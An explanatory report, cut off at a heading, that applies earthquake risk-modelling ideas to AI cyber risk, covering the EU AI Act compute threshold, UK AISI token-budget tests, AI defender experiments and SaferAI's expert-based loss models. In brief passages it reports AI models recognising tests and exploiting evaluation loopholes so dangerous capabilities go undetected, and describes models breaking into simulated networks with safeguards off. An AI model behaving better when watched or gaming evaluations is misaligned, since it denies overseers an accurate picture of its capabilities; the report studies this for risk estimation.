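Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The European Union's AI Act uses it to help decide which general-purpose models pose "systemic risk", which places extra duties on their providers. The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51* puts a model in that class if it has "high impact capabilities", which the Act presumes if training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations. The European Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, using the criteria in the Act's Annex XIII.

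In *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in April that the threshold reflected the technology of 2023 and that tens of models would probably pass it within months. Experts and EU governments had urged an update, but the Commission had not committed to one. Article 51 requires the Commission to amend the thresholds when necessary, but the threshold is still 10²⁵ in the consolidated text of 27 July 2026, which includes that month's amendments to the Act. The Commission's AI Office was to start enforcing the rules for general-purpose models a few days later, according to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026).

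Compute has the same strengths and weaknesses as an earthquake's magnitude. Each model has one value, which its developer can calculate from the training run. But that value describes the source of the hazard, which is far from any harm. AI Act Service Desk's *Recital 111*, part of the Act's explanatory text, describes compute as only "one of the relevant approximations for model capabilities". It counts operations that improve the model before deployment, including fine-tuning and generating artificial training data, which leaves out operations used to answer users. Yet the second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) finds that improvements increasingly come from techniques applied after initial training, such as letting models use more computing power to produce an answer.

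Compute is worse than magnitude in one respect, because developers get more capability from the same number of operations as their algorithms improve, whereas a magnitude 7 earthquake releases about as much energy now as it did in 1990. Suppose, for illustration, that the compute needed for a given capability falls to a third every year. A model trained with 10²⁵ operations in 2026 would then match one trained with 27 times as many in 2023. The release date would matter even among models with equal compute, and a sufficiency test checks for this kind of dependence. Engineers can also estimate the shaking at a site from an earthquake's magnitude, but the equivalent step for AI, from compute to a particular attack on a particular target, is mostly missing.

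Compute does offer hazard computability: a developer can forecast it before training starts, whereas capability tests require a model to test. The Act's notification rule makes use of this. According to the summary of AI Act Service Desk's *Article 52*, providers must notify the Commission within two weeks of when they meet the threshold or it becomes known that they will. They can argue against the classification at the same time. Because the threshold is a first screen that providers can contest, it doesn't have to predict losses well. Padgett, Nielson and DesRoches chose peak ground acceleration for bridges for similar reasons.

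Annex XIII goes well beyond compute. Its original text, which artificialintelligenceact.eu reproduces, contains seven criteria:

- the number of parameters in the model, meaning the values that training adjusts
- the quality or size of the training data
- training compute, or substitutes such as its cost, duration or energy use
- the kinds of input and output
- benchmarks and evaluations, including the model's autonomy and the tools it can use
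- reach in the EU market, presumed high from 10,000 registered business users
- the number of registered end-users

A catastrophe modeller would not put all of these into one intensity measure. Parameters, data and compute describe the source, as magnitude does for an earthquake. Benchmarks, autonomy and tools are closer to what a target would experience. The two user counts help estimate exposure and how often events happen, but reveal little about how severe each event is. The list therefore resembles the inputs to a whole risk model, and the Commission combines these inputs by judgement. Article 52, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, also allows the Commission to revise the criteria.

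None of the seven criteria covers safeguard strength. This is reasonable for the Act's purpose, because the classification determines who has to take protective measures, and a provider shouldn't escape that duty by pointing to safeguards it could later remove. Someone estimating losses, however, has to take safeguards into account.

### An example with invented numbers

The cost of leaving them out is easy to calculate in a made-up case. Suppose that the loss from an attack follows

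ln(loss) = a + b · capability − 2 · safeguard + error

where safeguard is 1 if the model's safeguards are on and 0 if they are off. The error follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.5, whatever the capability and the safeguards. All the numbers are invented. The modeller doesn't know the formula, and uses capability alone as the intensity measure.

Let L be the average loss at some level of capability with the safeguards off. Turning them on subtracts 2 from the logarithm of the loss, which multiplies the loss by e⁻² ≈ 0.135, so the average loss falls to about 0.135 L.

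Now suppose testers switch off the safeguards in every run to find out what the model can do without them. The safeguard term is zero throughout, and the regression on capability has a residual scatter of 0.5. The sufficiency check doesn't work either, because every run has the same safeguard value, so there is no slope to estimate however many runs the testers add. This is an extreme form of the Van Nuys problem with magnitude, because the omitted feature doesn't vary at all.

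The trouble starts when the modeller applies the curve to the outside world. If half of deployments have safeguards on, independently of capability, then

true average loss = 0.5 × L + 0.5 × 0.135 L = 0.568 L

The tests gave an average of L, so the modeller overstates the expected loss by a factor of 1 / 0.568 ≈ 1.76.

The opposite mistake is larger. If testers examine only a version with safeguards on, they get an average of 0.135 L. This estimate is too low by a factor of 1 / 0.135 ≈ 7.4 for a version without safeguards, whose true average is L. If nine deployments out of ten have safeguards on, the true average is 0.1 × L + 0.9 × 0.135 L = 0.222 L, and the one unprotected deployment accounts for 45% of it.

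| Safeguards in tests | Safeguards in deployment | Estimated loss | True loss | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always off | On in half | L | 0.568 L | 1.76 times too high |
| Always on | Always off | 0.135 L | L | 7.4 times too low |
| Always on | On in nine tenths | 0.135 L | 0.222 L | 1.6 times too low |
| On in half | On in half | 0.568 L | 0.568 L | None |

The test programme in the last row has no bias, but it scores worst on the efficiency test because mixing the two kinds of run adds the safeguard effect to the scatter, which rises to √(0.5² + 1²) ≈ 1.12. By the square rule, the modeller then needs five times as many runs for the same precision. A modeller who chose a programme by scatter alone would therefore pick a biased one.

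Finding the omission takes very little extra work. If 2 of the 12 runs have safeguards on, and those two are typical in capability, the estimated effect of safeguards has a standard error of about 0.39, a fifth of the true effect of 2. When the modeller adds safeguards to the measure, the scatter falls back to 0.5. Predicting losses still requires knowing what share of deployments have safeguards on, which test runs can't measure.

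The example assumes that safeguards are independent of capability. This is generous, because developers may well put the strongest safeguards on their most capable models. If the protected share rises by ten percentage points for each unit of capability, the slope estimated from real incidents will be b − 0.2 instead of b. If b is 0.2, capability would seem to have no effect on losses until somebody released a capable model without safeguards.

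### Where AI is harder than earthquakes

The 242 models in Epoch AI's index would be a larger record set than the 30 real records used at Van Nuys. But many of the models are successive versions from the same developer and probably share training data and methods, so a regression is likely to overpredict for all of those versions or underpredict for all of them. If the models came in families of ten, and errors within each family had a correlation of 0.5 (again an invented figure), the 242 models would provide about as much information as 242 / (1 + 9 × 0.5) = 44 independent ones.

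Testers can get round part of this problem by keeping the same model and changing the set-up. They can run it with safeguards on and off, or with small and large token budgets, which holds capability fixed as a sufficiency check requires. Earthquake engineers can repeat an earthquake with a longer duration only in a simulator. But estimating how damage rises with capability still requires more models, not more runs of the same one.

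Most AI tests also record a stand-in for harm, such as success on a simulated network. Engineers use stand-ins too, since their buildings are usually computer models, but simulating a building doesn't change the ground motion, whereas an AI model may behave differently when it is tested. Bengio and colleagues report that models more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release. If a model behaves better whenever it recognises a test, the result resembles the invented case in which every run had safeguards on, because all the records share a feature that deployments lack, and adding records won't reveal it. Testers can make some tests harder to recognise and check whether the errors change, but this works only to the extent that the model doesn't recognise those tests.

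Data on actual losses are scarce. Touzet and colleagues list the lack of historical data among the reasons for uncertainty about AI risk, and Bengio and colleagues find that systematic data on frequency and severity remain limited even for well-documented harms, such as AI-generated scams and fraud. Modellers could instead use tests to link the intensity measure to an intermediate response, such as a successful break-in. They could then use past break-ins to link that response to financial losses, because a stolen customer database may cost a company much the same whether or not the thief used AI. This approach fails if AI changes the attack after the break-in, for example by letting the intruder search every file in an hour. For harms with no precedent, modellers have to rely on experts' estimates.

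The last difference is that developers may train their models towards a published score, whereas earthquakes don't respond to the choice of intensity measure. Epoch AI acknowledges that developers can optimise for certain benchmarks, which leads its index to overestimate some models. If training for the benchmarks adds g points to a model's score without adding any useful ability, the expected logarithm of the loss is a + b(score − g), so predicting it from the score alone gives a value that is b · g too high. If g were the same for every developer, it would only shift the curve. If g differs between developers, the score is insufficient, because knowing who trained a model improves the prediction at any given score. If g grows over time, a curve fitted to last year's data will overestimate this year's losses.

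Epoch AI sees some evidence that developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download, optimise for benchmarks more aggressively. By the rough rule from the index's launch, five points of such gains would make a model's time horizon look twice as long as it is. Users may also find it easier to strip the safeguards from an open-weight model, which would have the opposite effect by raising losses at a given score. Epoch AI runs its own evaluations and collects results from independent leaderboards, which protects the index against developers who report only their best results, but not against training towards the benchmarks. Secret or frequently replaced test questions offer better protection, and a modeller can also look for trends in the errors by developer and release date.

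Economists call the general problem Goodhart's law, which says that a statistical relationship tends to break down once people use it as a target. The direction of the error depends on what people stand to gain. A developer wants a high score when selling a model, but may want a low one if legal duties apply above a threshold. It could, for example, stop training just short of 10²⁵ operations and compensate by using more computing power when the model runs.

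Medicine has a test for this kind of failure. Drug trials often measure a surrogate endpoint, such as blood pressure, because waiting for strokes or deaths takes years. In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice set out conditions for relying on a surrogate, the central one being

P(true endpoint | surrogate, treatment) = P(true endpoint | surrogate)

This is the sufficiency formula with treatment in place of magnitude and distance. A surrogate failed this test badly in the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial. Irregular heartbeats after a heart attack predict death, and the drugs encainide and flecainide suppressed them, but more patients died on the drugs than on a placebo. The link between irregular heartbeats and death came from observing patients, and it did not hold once doctors intervened on the heartbeat. A new way of raising benchmark scores is a similar intervention, so a modeller has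 to check the link between scores and harm again on models trained that way.

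## Capability scores: UK tests that varied the token budget

In 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, measured how much a capability score depends on the token budget. This budget limits how many tokens (words or parts of words) a model can read and write during a task, including its reasoning. AISI gave the same models the same tasks and recorded how often they succeeded as the budget rose.

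Until late 2025, a small token budget had little effect on test results, because most models lost track of long tasks or failed to recover from mistakes and so gained little from extra tokens. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a March 2026 experiment with the security company Irregular, found that newer models made good use of budgets 10 to 50 times larger than usual. They solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. The success rate rose roughly with the logarithm of the budget, so each doubling added about the same number of percentage points.

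### How a time horizon is fitted

AISI expresses much of this work as time horizons. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* explains the method. Its "narrow" cyber tasks are self-contained exercises in finding and exploiting a security weakness, and each has an estimate of how long a human expert would need. For over a third of the tasks, AISI timed experts doing the work, and for the rest it relied on experts' estimates. It then fits a curve to the model's success rate, which tends to fall as tasks get longer. The standard curve is

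P(success) = 1 / (1 + (T / H)^k)

where T is the human time for the task, H is the length of task at which the model succeeds half the time, and k sets how steeply success falls. AISI usually reports the 80% horizon. Setting P to 0.8 gives (T / H)^k = 1/4, so

80% horizon = H / 4^(1/k)

If k is 1, the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon. AISI estimated an 80% horizon of 16 minutes for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 with 2.5 million tokens per task.

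*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), the technical paper behind AISI's later results, counts a run as a success at a given token budget only if the model produced the correct answer within that many tokens. Testers can therefore run a model once with a large budget and score the same run at every smaller one. This assumes that the model would have worked the same way with a smaller budget.

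A limit affects long tasks most because they need more tokens. AISI's *More compute, more capability* compares human time with the fewest tokens that any agent needed to solve a task, across 211 software tasks from METR and 78 of AISI's cyber tasks. The relationship is a power law:

tokens needed ≈ c · T^β, with β between about 0.7 and 1.0

So a task that takes a person twice as long needs between 1.6 and 2 times as many tokens. The Last Ones, one of AISI's simulated company networks, would take a human expert about 20 hours to break into, and no model did it with fewer than 30 million tokens, or 1.5 million per human hour. At that rate, a budget of 2.5 million tokens would run out on any task longer than an hour and forty minutes, though models could still make a full attempt at shorter tasks. The fitted curve then falls too early, so the estimated horizon is too short.

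The power law is only a rough guide. AISI warns that tasks vary a lot around it, and its own rounded examples don't fit the exponent well. In those examples, a one-minute task takes thousands of tokens and a week-long task takes billions, about a million times as many. Even with an exponent of 1, going from a minute to a 40-hour week would multiply the tokens by only 2,400. One possible reason is that the fitted exponent is too low, because the data contain only tasks that some agent solved and so probably leave out the long tasks that need the most tokens.

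### Horizons at 2.5 and 50 million tokens

When AISI raised the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens, its estimate of the 80% horizon for the most capable models rose from roughly 2 hours to 14. The horizon of one recent model rose from around 40 minutes to around 4 hours. The horizons therefore grew sevenfold and sixfold, while the budget grew 20-fold. If tokens had been the only limit, the power law would predict 20-fold growth in the horizon with an exponent of 1, and 72-fold growth with an exponent of 0.7, so the models must also have failed for other reasons.

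The token budget also affects how fast models appear to improve. For models released over the previous year, the fitted trend was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. At that ratio, a horizon that appears to double every eight months with the smaller budget would double every five months with the larger one.

It is safer to read the 14-hour figure as "about as long as this suite can measure". The longest task in the suite takes 12 hours, and only six take eight hours or more. AISI had earlier kept the 2.5 million token limit partly because, without it, models succeeded so often that it couldn't calculate a horizon. When a model solves nearly every task, the results don't show where its success rate would start to fall. The later estimates use a penalised fit, which discourages extreme curves and so always produces an answer, but that answer depends partly on the penalty.

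The 2-hour figure is also odd, because Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed all six of the longest tasks on every attempt, even with the 2.5 million token limit. If a horizon of about 2 hours applies to that model, its failures must have come on shorter tasks, and the time a task takes humans was a poor predictor of whether the model would complete it.

### Why a constant correction fails

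If the horizon at 2.5 million tokens is the intensity measure and success on a task is the response, the measure isn't sufficient with respect to the budget. A model's horizon at 2.5 million tokens doesn't change when an attacker buys more tokens, but its success rate goes up. Since the response is only success on a test, the result doesn't show how much the budget changes financial losses.

The direction of the bias depends on how much attackers spend. When AISI set the limit at 50 million tokens, a run cost about $10 on average and always less than $60, which almost any criminal could afford. A damage function fitted to tests at 2.5 million tokens would therefore understate what serious attackers can do.

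The steeper trend means that newer models gain more from the larger budget, so multiplying every horizon by seven would not work. Each time the horizon doubles on the small budget, it grows by a factor of 2^1.6 ≈ 3 on the large one, so the correction factor has to grow by about half. If the factor is seven for the best current models, the trend implies a factor of only about three for older models with a quarter of their small-budget horizon. A correction measured on those older models would badly underestimate the large-budget horizons of the new ones.

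Individual models also deviate from the trend. The trend implies a correction of about 3.6 for a model with a 40-minute horizon on the small budget, but the one AISI describes improved by a factor of six. AISI's figures are rounded, so the exact gap is unreliable. Even so, it is safest to measure each model at more than one budget.

### Where extra tokens add little

The token budget matters much less for some kinds of task. McFadyen and colleagues gave six models from Anthropic and OpenAI far more tokens than testers normally use on five benchmarks outside cybersecurity. The table shows the average gain from the extra tokens.

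| Benchmark | Subject | Usual budget (tokens) | Raised to | Gain (points out of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert knowledge | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath | Mathematics | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench | Computer tasks by typed command | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Software engineering | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
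| HealthBench | Medicine | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 on the benchmark's own scale |

The health result is the best evidence against a general rule that larger budgets raise scores. Scores barely moved when the budget rose more than 600-fold, because all six models had levelled off within the usual 16,000 tokens. For these questions, a fixed-budget score is nearly sufficient with respect to the budget. AISI suggests that extra tokens help most when a model can check its own work, for example by running a program, and do little when feedback is weak or absent. McFadyen and colleagues add that their simple agent or the automatic grader may have hidden some improvement on the health questions.

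The software results look similar but have a different cause. Testers already use large token budgets for those benchmarks, so increasing them further added little. But AISI reports a rise of about 25% on the same two benchmarks between 1 million and 10 million tokens. Whether a software score passes the sufficiency test therefore depends on the token budget the tester used. The mathematics result is less certain because it comes from only twelve problems and the gain varied widely between models.

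*Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), reports that performance plateaus past a certain number of tokens for models from every release period it examined. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* reports no plateau for seven models on two simulated networks. These findings are compatible if performance plateaus at different token budgets for different tasks and models. On The Last Ones, McFadyen and colleagues found three of five models still improving as they approached 100 million tokens. The oldest model had plateaued at a low level, and the newest had plateaued after completing most of the steps.

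MIRI also found that models trained with more compute scored higher at any budget. A fixed-budget score may therefore rank models roughly correctly but get the size of the differences between them wrong, and a damage function depends on those differences.

Even the order of the models does not hold on every task. AISI reports that newer models do worse than their predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the suite.

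The total budget is also an incomplete measure, because an attacker can use it for one long attempt or several short ones. On Humanity's Last Exam, McFadyen and colleagues found that one long run solved 42% of the questions, while ten shorter runs with the same total budget solved 61%. They counted a question as solved if any run got it right. This scoring would overstate performance on a medical question, where the user may not know which answer to believe, but it is reasonable for a break-in, where the attacker can usually tell which attempt worked. Newer models gained less from splitting the budget, so a correction for splitting would also change over time.

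### A fixed budget, a curve or a cost

The simplest remedy is to fix a token budget and state it. METR (2026) describes this as the typical way to report evaluations, and it makes scores comparable between models. It works best if the budget is close to what attackers would spend. But as tokens get cheaper, attackers can buy more of them for the same money, so a budget that was realistic last year may be too small now. If testers raise it, they can't compare the new scores with older results unless they run the older models again.

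A curve of performance against budget avoids that choice. Brown proposed evaluating models this way in *Implications of Large-Scale Test-Time Compute*, a talk at the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, and McFadyen and colleagues also recommend it. The modeller then needs to know how often attackers use each budget, just as Baker and Cornell's first remedy requires knowing how often each value occurs. Doing many long runs is also expensive, so AISI is trying to forecast high-budget results from cheaper runs.

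Irregular proposes returning to a single number, cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts, including failures, divided by the number of successes. In an invented example, testers make 100 attempts and stop each one once it has cost $2. Five succeed for a total of $200, or $40 per success. With a limit of $10, thirty succeed for $800, or about $27 each. With a limit of $40, thirty-five succeed for $2,800, or $80 each, because most of the extra money goes to runs that still fail. An attacker who knew when to give up would pay the lowest cost per success across all limits. In their own data on difficult tasks, AISI and Irregular also found that cost per success fell and then rose as the limit increased.

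Unlike a benchmark score, this number can be compared directly with what a criminal expects to gain, so a loss modeller can use it to estimate which targets are worth attacking. But it changes with token prices, and it is undefined for a model that never succeeds.

AISI's test of December 2026 shows both the appeal and the problems of using cost per success as a measure. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a simulated company network with stronger security than The Last Ones and no deliberately planted way in. The two OpenAI models in the title broke into it in every completed run, without human help, and GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost was $168. OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, so its cost per success is undefined, and the measure can't show how close it came to succeeding.

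The $168 is a median, so it isn't quite a cost per success either. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs. Its cost per success is therefore the mean cost of a run, which a few long runs can pull well above the median. *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (Thesis9, 2026) estimates that the quickest run cost $50. If that was also the cheapest of the 12, and the logarithms of the costs follow a bell curve, their standard deviation is very roughly 0.7 and the mean cost is about $220.

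Twelve successes out of twelve are also compatible with a true success rate of around 80%, which would raise the expected cost by another quarter. The price applies only under the test's conditions. AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, a set-up error gave the models a head start, and, as Thesis9 notes, no security team was watching.

### What active defenders change

Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, used AI agents as defenders to test how much a security team might matter. An attacking agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 tried to break into simulated networks, first unopposed and then against an agent that tightened security settings and responded to intrusions. The attacker captured between 41% and 100% of its targets when unopposed, and a reported 0% to 55% when defenders were present.

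The attacker was the same model in both conditions, so its capability score can't explain the difference. Unlike the effect of the token budget, this difference doesn't make the score insufficient, because the defenders are part of the target and the difference is therefore in vulnerability.

The two ranges overstate how reliably defence works. The 41% is a total for eight networks, of which only two appear in the defended tests. For those two, a direct comparison is possible:

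| Network | No defender | Defender on one machine | Defenders covering every machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 machines | 6 of 6 targets captured | 4 of 6 | 0 of 6 |
| 30 machines | 20 of 30 | 18 to 21 of 30 | 0 of 30 |

Protecting a single machine hardly helped on the larger network, because the attacker went round it. The defender's quality also mattered. On a simulated corporate network, the attacker captured 11 of 13 machines when unopposed and 11 again when the defender ran a smaller model. Against a defender running Claude Opus 4.6, it captured 6 and needed three times as long. The reported maximum of 55% appears to be these 6 machines divided by the original 11. It excludes the weaker defences, under which the attacker still captured 60% to 85% of its targets.

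A larger time budget may partly explain why the attacker did better unopposed than against defenders. On a network modelled on two organisations, it took control of 16 machines unopposed and none against either defender. But the unopposed attack took about 48 hours over five sessions, whereas Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues ended the defended runs after about five and seven hours, when the attacker had stopped making progress. In an unopposed session of just over four hours, the attacker had taken only three machines. To separate the effect of defence from that of time, testers would have to give the attacker the same budget in both conditions and repeat each run several times.

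## Capability scores: expert estimates of cyber losses and a laboratory trial

The UK tests recorded whether an AI model broke into a network, but not how much the break-in would cost. In December 2025 SaferAI, an AI risk management organisation, published nine risk models of cybercrime, each of which converts benchmark scores into an expected yearly loss in dollars. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) describes them, and *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) explains the general method. The benchmark score serves as the intensity measure, and experts' estimates replace a damage function fitted to data.

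### From a benchmark score to a yearly loss

Each risk model describes one kind of attack, defined by the attacker, the target and the method. The nine range from an amateur who diverts a company's invoice payments to a state agency that steals weapons designs. In the scenario that human experts worked through, a gang of about ten criminals breaks into a small or medium-sized company, copies its data, encrypts its computers and demands a ransom. The expected loss is a product of four factors:

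yearly loss = gangs × attempts per gang × probability of success × damage per success

The probability of success is itself the product of the probabilities of each step in the attack, because the gang has to complete them all. Each one is the probability that a step works if the previous step did. The steps come from MITRE ATT&CK, a widely used catalogue of attackers' tactics.

SaferAI first estimated a baseline without useful AI, drawing on incident reports, government figures and security companies' data. Its most likely values are ten gangs, each making 200 attempts a year. They succeed 60% of the time at getting in, 50% at running their own software, 70% at gaining administrator rights, 65% at spreading through the network and 80% at the final encryption. Multiplying these five rates gives an overall success rate of about 11%, or roughly 220 successful attacks a year. If 30% of the victims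 pay the $100,000 the gang hopes for, ransoms come to about $6.6 million. This total is a rough guide, because it leaves out recovery costs and the steps that already succeed at least 85% of the time.

The baseline is very uncertain even before AI's effect is added. SaferAI estimates that there are 1 to 40 gangs, each making 75 to 500 attempts a year, so the yearly total could be anywhere from 75 to 20,000 attempts. One cybersecurity expert reviewed each baseline. To test whether reviewers simply accept the numbers they are given, Murray and colleagues falsified three of the twelve probabilities in one model, and the reviewer objected to all three. This result is reassuring, but it comes from a single reviewer who knew that some values might be false.

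For each factor, SaferAI chose one of two benchmarks as the indicator: Cybench, a set of 40 exercises from hacking competitions, or BountyBench, which is built from real vulnerabilities that companies paid outsiders to find. Experts then estimated the factor at five levels of AI capability, each represented by a task from that benchmark. At each level, they had to assume that criminals had an AI model and that the task was the hardest one the model could solve more than nine times in ten.

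Finally, a computer simulation combines the estimates. It picks an expert at random, draws a value for every factor from that expert's ranges, multiplies the values to get a yearly loss, and repeats the process many times. Using one expert per run matters because an expert who expects AI to help criminals a great deal at one step probably expects the same at other steps.

The method grew out of a smaller study, *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025). In a two-hour workshop, seven experts estimated how likely a criminal group was to develop and deploy malware successfully, given the hardest Cybench task its AI model could solve. The easiest task took the fastest human team 7 minutes, and the hardest took five and a half hours. After the researchers excluded two experts who had misread the question, the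 estimated chance of success was 30–35% with the models of the time and 40–65% with a model that could solve the whole benchmark, against 25% without AI.

### What the nine models found

SaferAI ran its models at two levels of AI capability. The lower level represents the best systems of autumn 2025. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 had solved 55% of the 37 Cybench tasks it attempted, and an OpenAI coding agent had the best BountyBench result for detecting vulnerabilities, at 12.5%. The higher level is saturation, at which an AI model reliably completes every task. Saturation was hypothetical when the experts made their estimates, but it may describe current models better than the lower level does, given GPT-6.2 Astra's results on AISI's hardened network.

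At the lower level, AI increased the expected loss in seven of the nine scenarios, and at saturation the expected losses were much higher still. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact figures for decisions.

In the other two scenarios, the expected loss fell when criminals got AI. Simulated experts supplied these estimates. They argued that AI tools would sometimes mislead skilled attackers, but part of the fall comes from the arithmetic. For quantities such as the number of gangs, the simulation calculates the average as

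average = (lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) / 6

If the most likely number of gangs is 10 and the range is 1 to 40, the average is 13.5. If an estimator keeps 10 as the most likely value but narrows the range to 5 to 15, the average drops to 10 and the expected loss falls by about a quarter. Murray and colleagues report that the simulated experts often narrowed the ranges in this way.

### How SaferAI chose its indicators

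SaferAI considered about two dozen cybersecurity benchmarks and rejected nearly all of them. Its main criteria are that the best models score well below the maximum, that the research community accepts the benchmark, and that the tasks resemble the steps in the risk model. It also requires, mainly for convenience, that the scoring not depend on another AI system, that the tasks be realistic and self-contained, and that they can be ranked by difficulty.

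Relevance comes closest to efficiency, since a benchmark that resembles the attack should predict its outcome more closely. But experts judge relevance by reading the tasks, whereas engineers measure efficiency by comparing predictions with outcomes. Peak ground acceleration seems relevant to a building's drift, yet it came close to last at Van Nuys. The rule against saturated benchmarks ensures that scores vary enough to distinguish between models, which any efficiency test requires. Fixed scoring prevents old results from shifting, as they do on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Acceptance by other researchers is not directly related to efficiency or sufficiency.

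Murray and colleagues also propose a check that resembles the engineers' criterion of practicality. If experts expect hardly any more harm at the top of a benchmark's range than at the bottom, it may be the wrong benchmark. In their study, estimates rose more steeply with BountyBench than with Cybench. They rightly hesitate to call BountyBench the better indicator, because the five tasks chosen from it may cover a wider range of difficulty. In earthquake engineering, Khosravikia and Clayton made the same objection to comparing slopes.

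None of the criteria covers whether other properties of the model or the attack still matter once the score is known. Murray and colleagues accept that they do, and write that a mapping in which capability fully explained risk would be desirable but is not feasible because the links are too complex. They therefore ask experts to account for these other properties. This can work if the experts allow for the right mix of them, but the estimate then depends on what each expert happens to imagine.

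SaferAI's method of converting results into a single level creates its own sufficiency problem. It ranks the 47 BountyBench tasks from easiest to hardest and adds up the ranks of those a model has solved. The OpenAI agent solved five, ranked 3, 5, 29, 35 and 41, which sum to 113. The ranks from 1 to 14 sum to 105, and adding the fifteenth would exceed 113, so SaferAI treats the agent as able to solve the first 14 tasks and nothing harder. An agent that solved only those 14 would get the same level. But a company with good basic security would have more reason to fear the OpenAI agent, because it can find a few difficult vulnerabilities rather than many easy ones.

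### How far the experts disagreed

SaferAI approached 43 cybersecurity experts for the ransomware scenario, and nine took part. For each of ten factors at each of five capability levels, they gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lay between those two. Each expert therefore gave 50 sets of estimates. They then discussed their reasons in an online workshop and estimated everything again, without having to agree.

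The experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of gangs or the size of the damage, than about probabilities. Their disagreement about quantities also grew as the benchmark task became harder, while their disagreement about probabilities stayed about the same. Murray and colleagues point out that this contrast may arise partly because a probability can't exceed 1, whereas a ransom has no upper limit. For example, encryption already succeeds 80% of the time, so two experts who both expect AI to help can differ by at most 20 percentage points.

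The experts also varied in how well they judged their own uncertainty. Murray and colleagues checked whether each expert gave wider ranges when their best guess was further from the group's average. The correlation ranged from 0.08 to 0.8 across experts, with a mean of 0.38. One expert apparently overlooked the baseline and gave a value three times lower, and another gave the same answer for one factor at every capability level.

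To cover the other eight scenarios, SaferAI used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to simulate five experts, such as a malware analyst and a network defender. In the ransomware scenario, where they could be compared with human experts, their probability estimates were within 6% of the human ones on average. Their estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower, and the increase in total loss from the human estimates was in places more than ten times as large. The simulated experts also agreed with one another more than the humans did, but their agreement is weak evidence of accuracy because all five share one model's training and probably its mistakes.

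The uncertainty about total losses grew with capability in almost all of the nine scenarios. In the ransomware scenario, the human experts' distribution also had a longer tail of very large losses at higher capability levels, while the simulated experts' uncertainty followed no clear pattern and was smallest at the 2025 level. Murray and colleagues then calculated how far the distribution of losses would shift if one of the four factors were known exactly. All four contributed to the uncertainty to a similar degree. Most AI tests provide evidence only on attack success, and better evidence on that alone would leave much of the uncertainty.

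### Why agreement would not prove efficiency

The experts estimate the height of the damage curve at a given score, so the spread of their estimates measures their uncertainty about the curve. It doesn't measure residual scatter, which is how far real attacks fall from the curve and would remain even if everyone knew exactly where the curve lies. A narrow spread of expert opinion therefore doesn't show that the benchmark predicts losses well.

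Suppose that nine experts agree that the median loss at a certain score is $1 million, and that they are right. If the residual scatter is 1.5, about two thirds of attacks cost between $220,000 and $4.5 million, so the score is an inefficient measure despite the perfect agreement. Now suppose that the experts' guesses range from $300,000 to $3 million, but that every attack at this score really costs within 10% of $1 million. The score is then highly efficient, and a few recorded attacks would settle the argument. (All these figures are invented.)

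SaferAI's method keeps the two separate by leaving out residual scatter. SaferAI tells its simulated experts that success varies between attempts with the attacker's skill and the target's defences, and asks them for the average over all attempts. Murray and colleagues state that the randomness in the simulation comes only from uncertainty about the factors, not from variation between outcomes. They mention a two-level simulation that would include both, but omitted it to keep the first version simple.

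This is a reasonable choice for an expected yearly loss, which depends only on averages. It is less suitable for an insurer who needs to know the chance of a very bad year. Even the average is hard to estimate without considering scatter. If losses follow a bell curve on the logarithmic scale, the average exceeds the median by a factor of e^(s²/2), which is about 3 when s = 1.5. An expert who reports the cost of a typical attack would then underestimate the average by a factor of about three. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that their method probably underestimates risk when rare, enormous losses make up much of the total.

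The experts' reasons are more useful for testing sufficiency than their numbers, because they suggest properties that the score leaves out. In the workshop, some experts argued that models good at hacking used to be good at persuasion too, because both skills came from the same general training, but that newer training methods can improve technical skills without improving writing. If so, two models with the same Cybench score could differ in how much money they help extract in ransom negotiations, depending on how their developers trained them. Others argued that AI would help weaker gangs more than stronger ones, so the gang's own skill could also matter. Testers could hold the score fixed while varying the model's training and the gang's skill.

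SaferAI deliberately omitted safeguards from its models. The models assume that criminals have full access to the AI's capabilities, either by getting round the safeguards or by modifying an open-weight model. Murray and colleagues defend this assumption because even leading models can still be tricked into helping, and they suggest multiplying by the probability of access once safeguards improve. That probability should apply only to the harm that AI adds. If losses are $10 million without AI and $30 million with it, and half of the criminals get access, the expected loss is $20 million. Halving the full $30 million would give $15 million, which wrongly assumes that criminals without access stop attacking.

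### A randomised trial with novices

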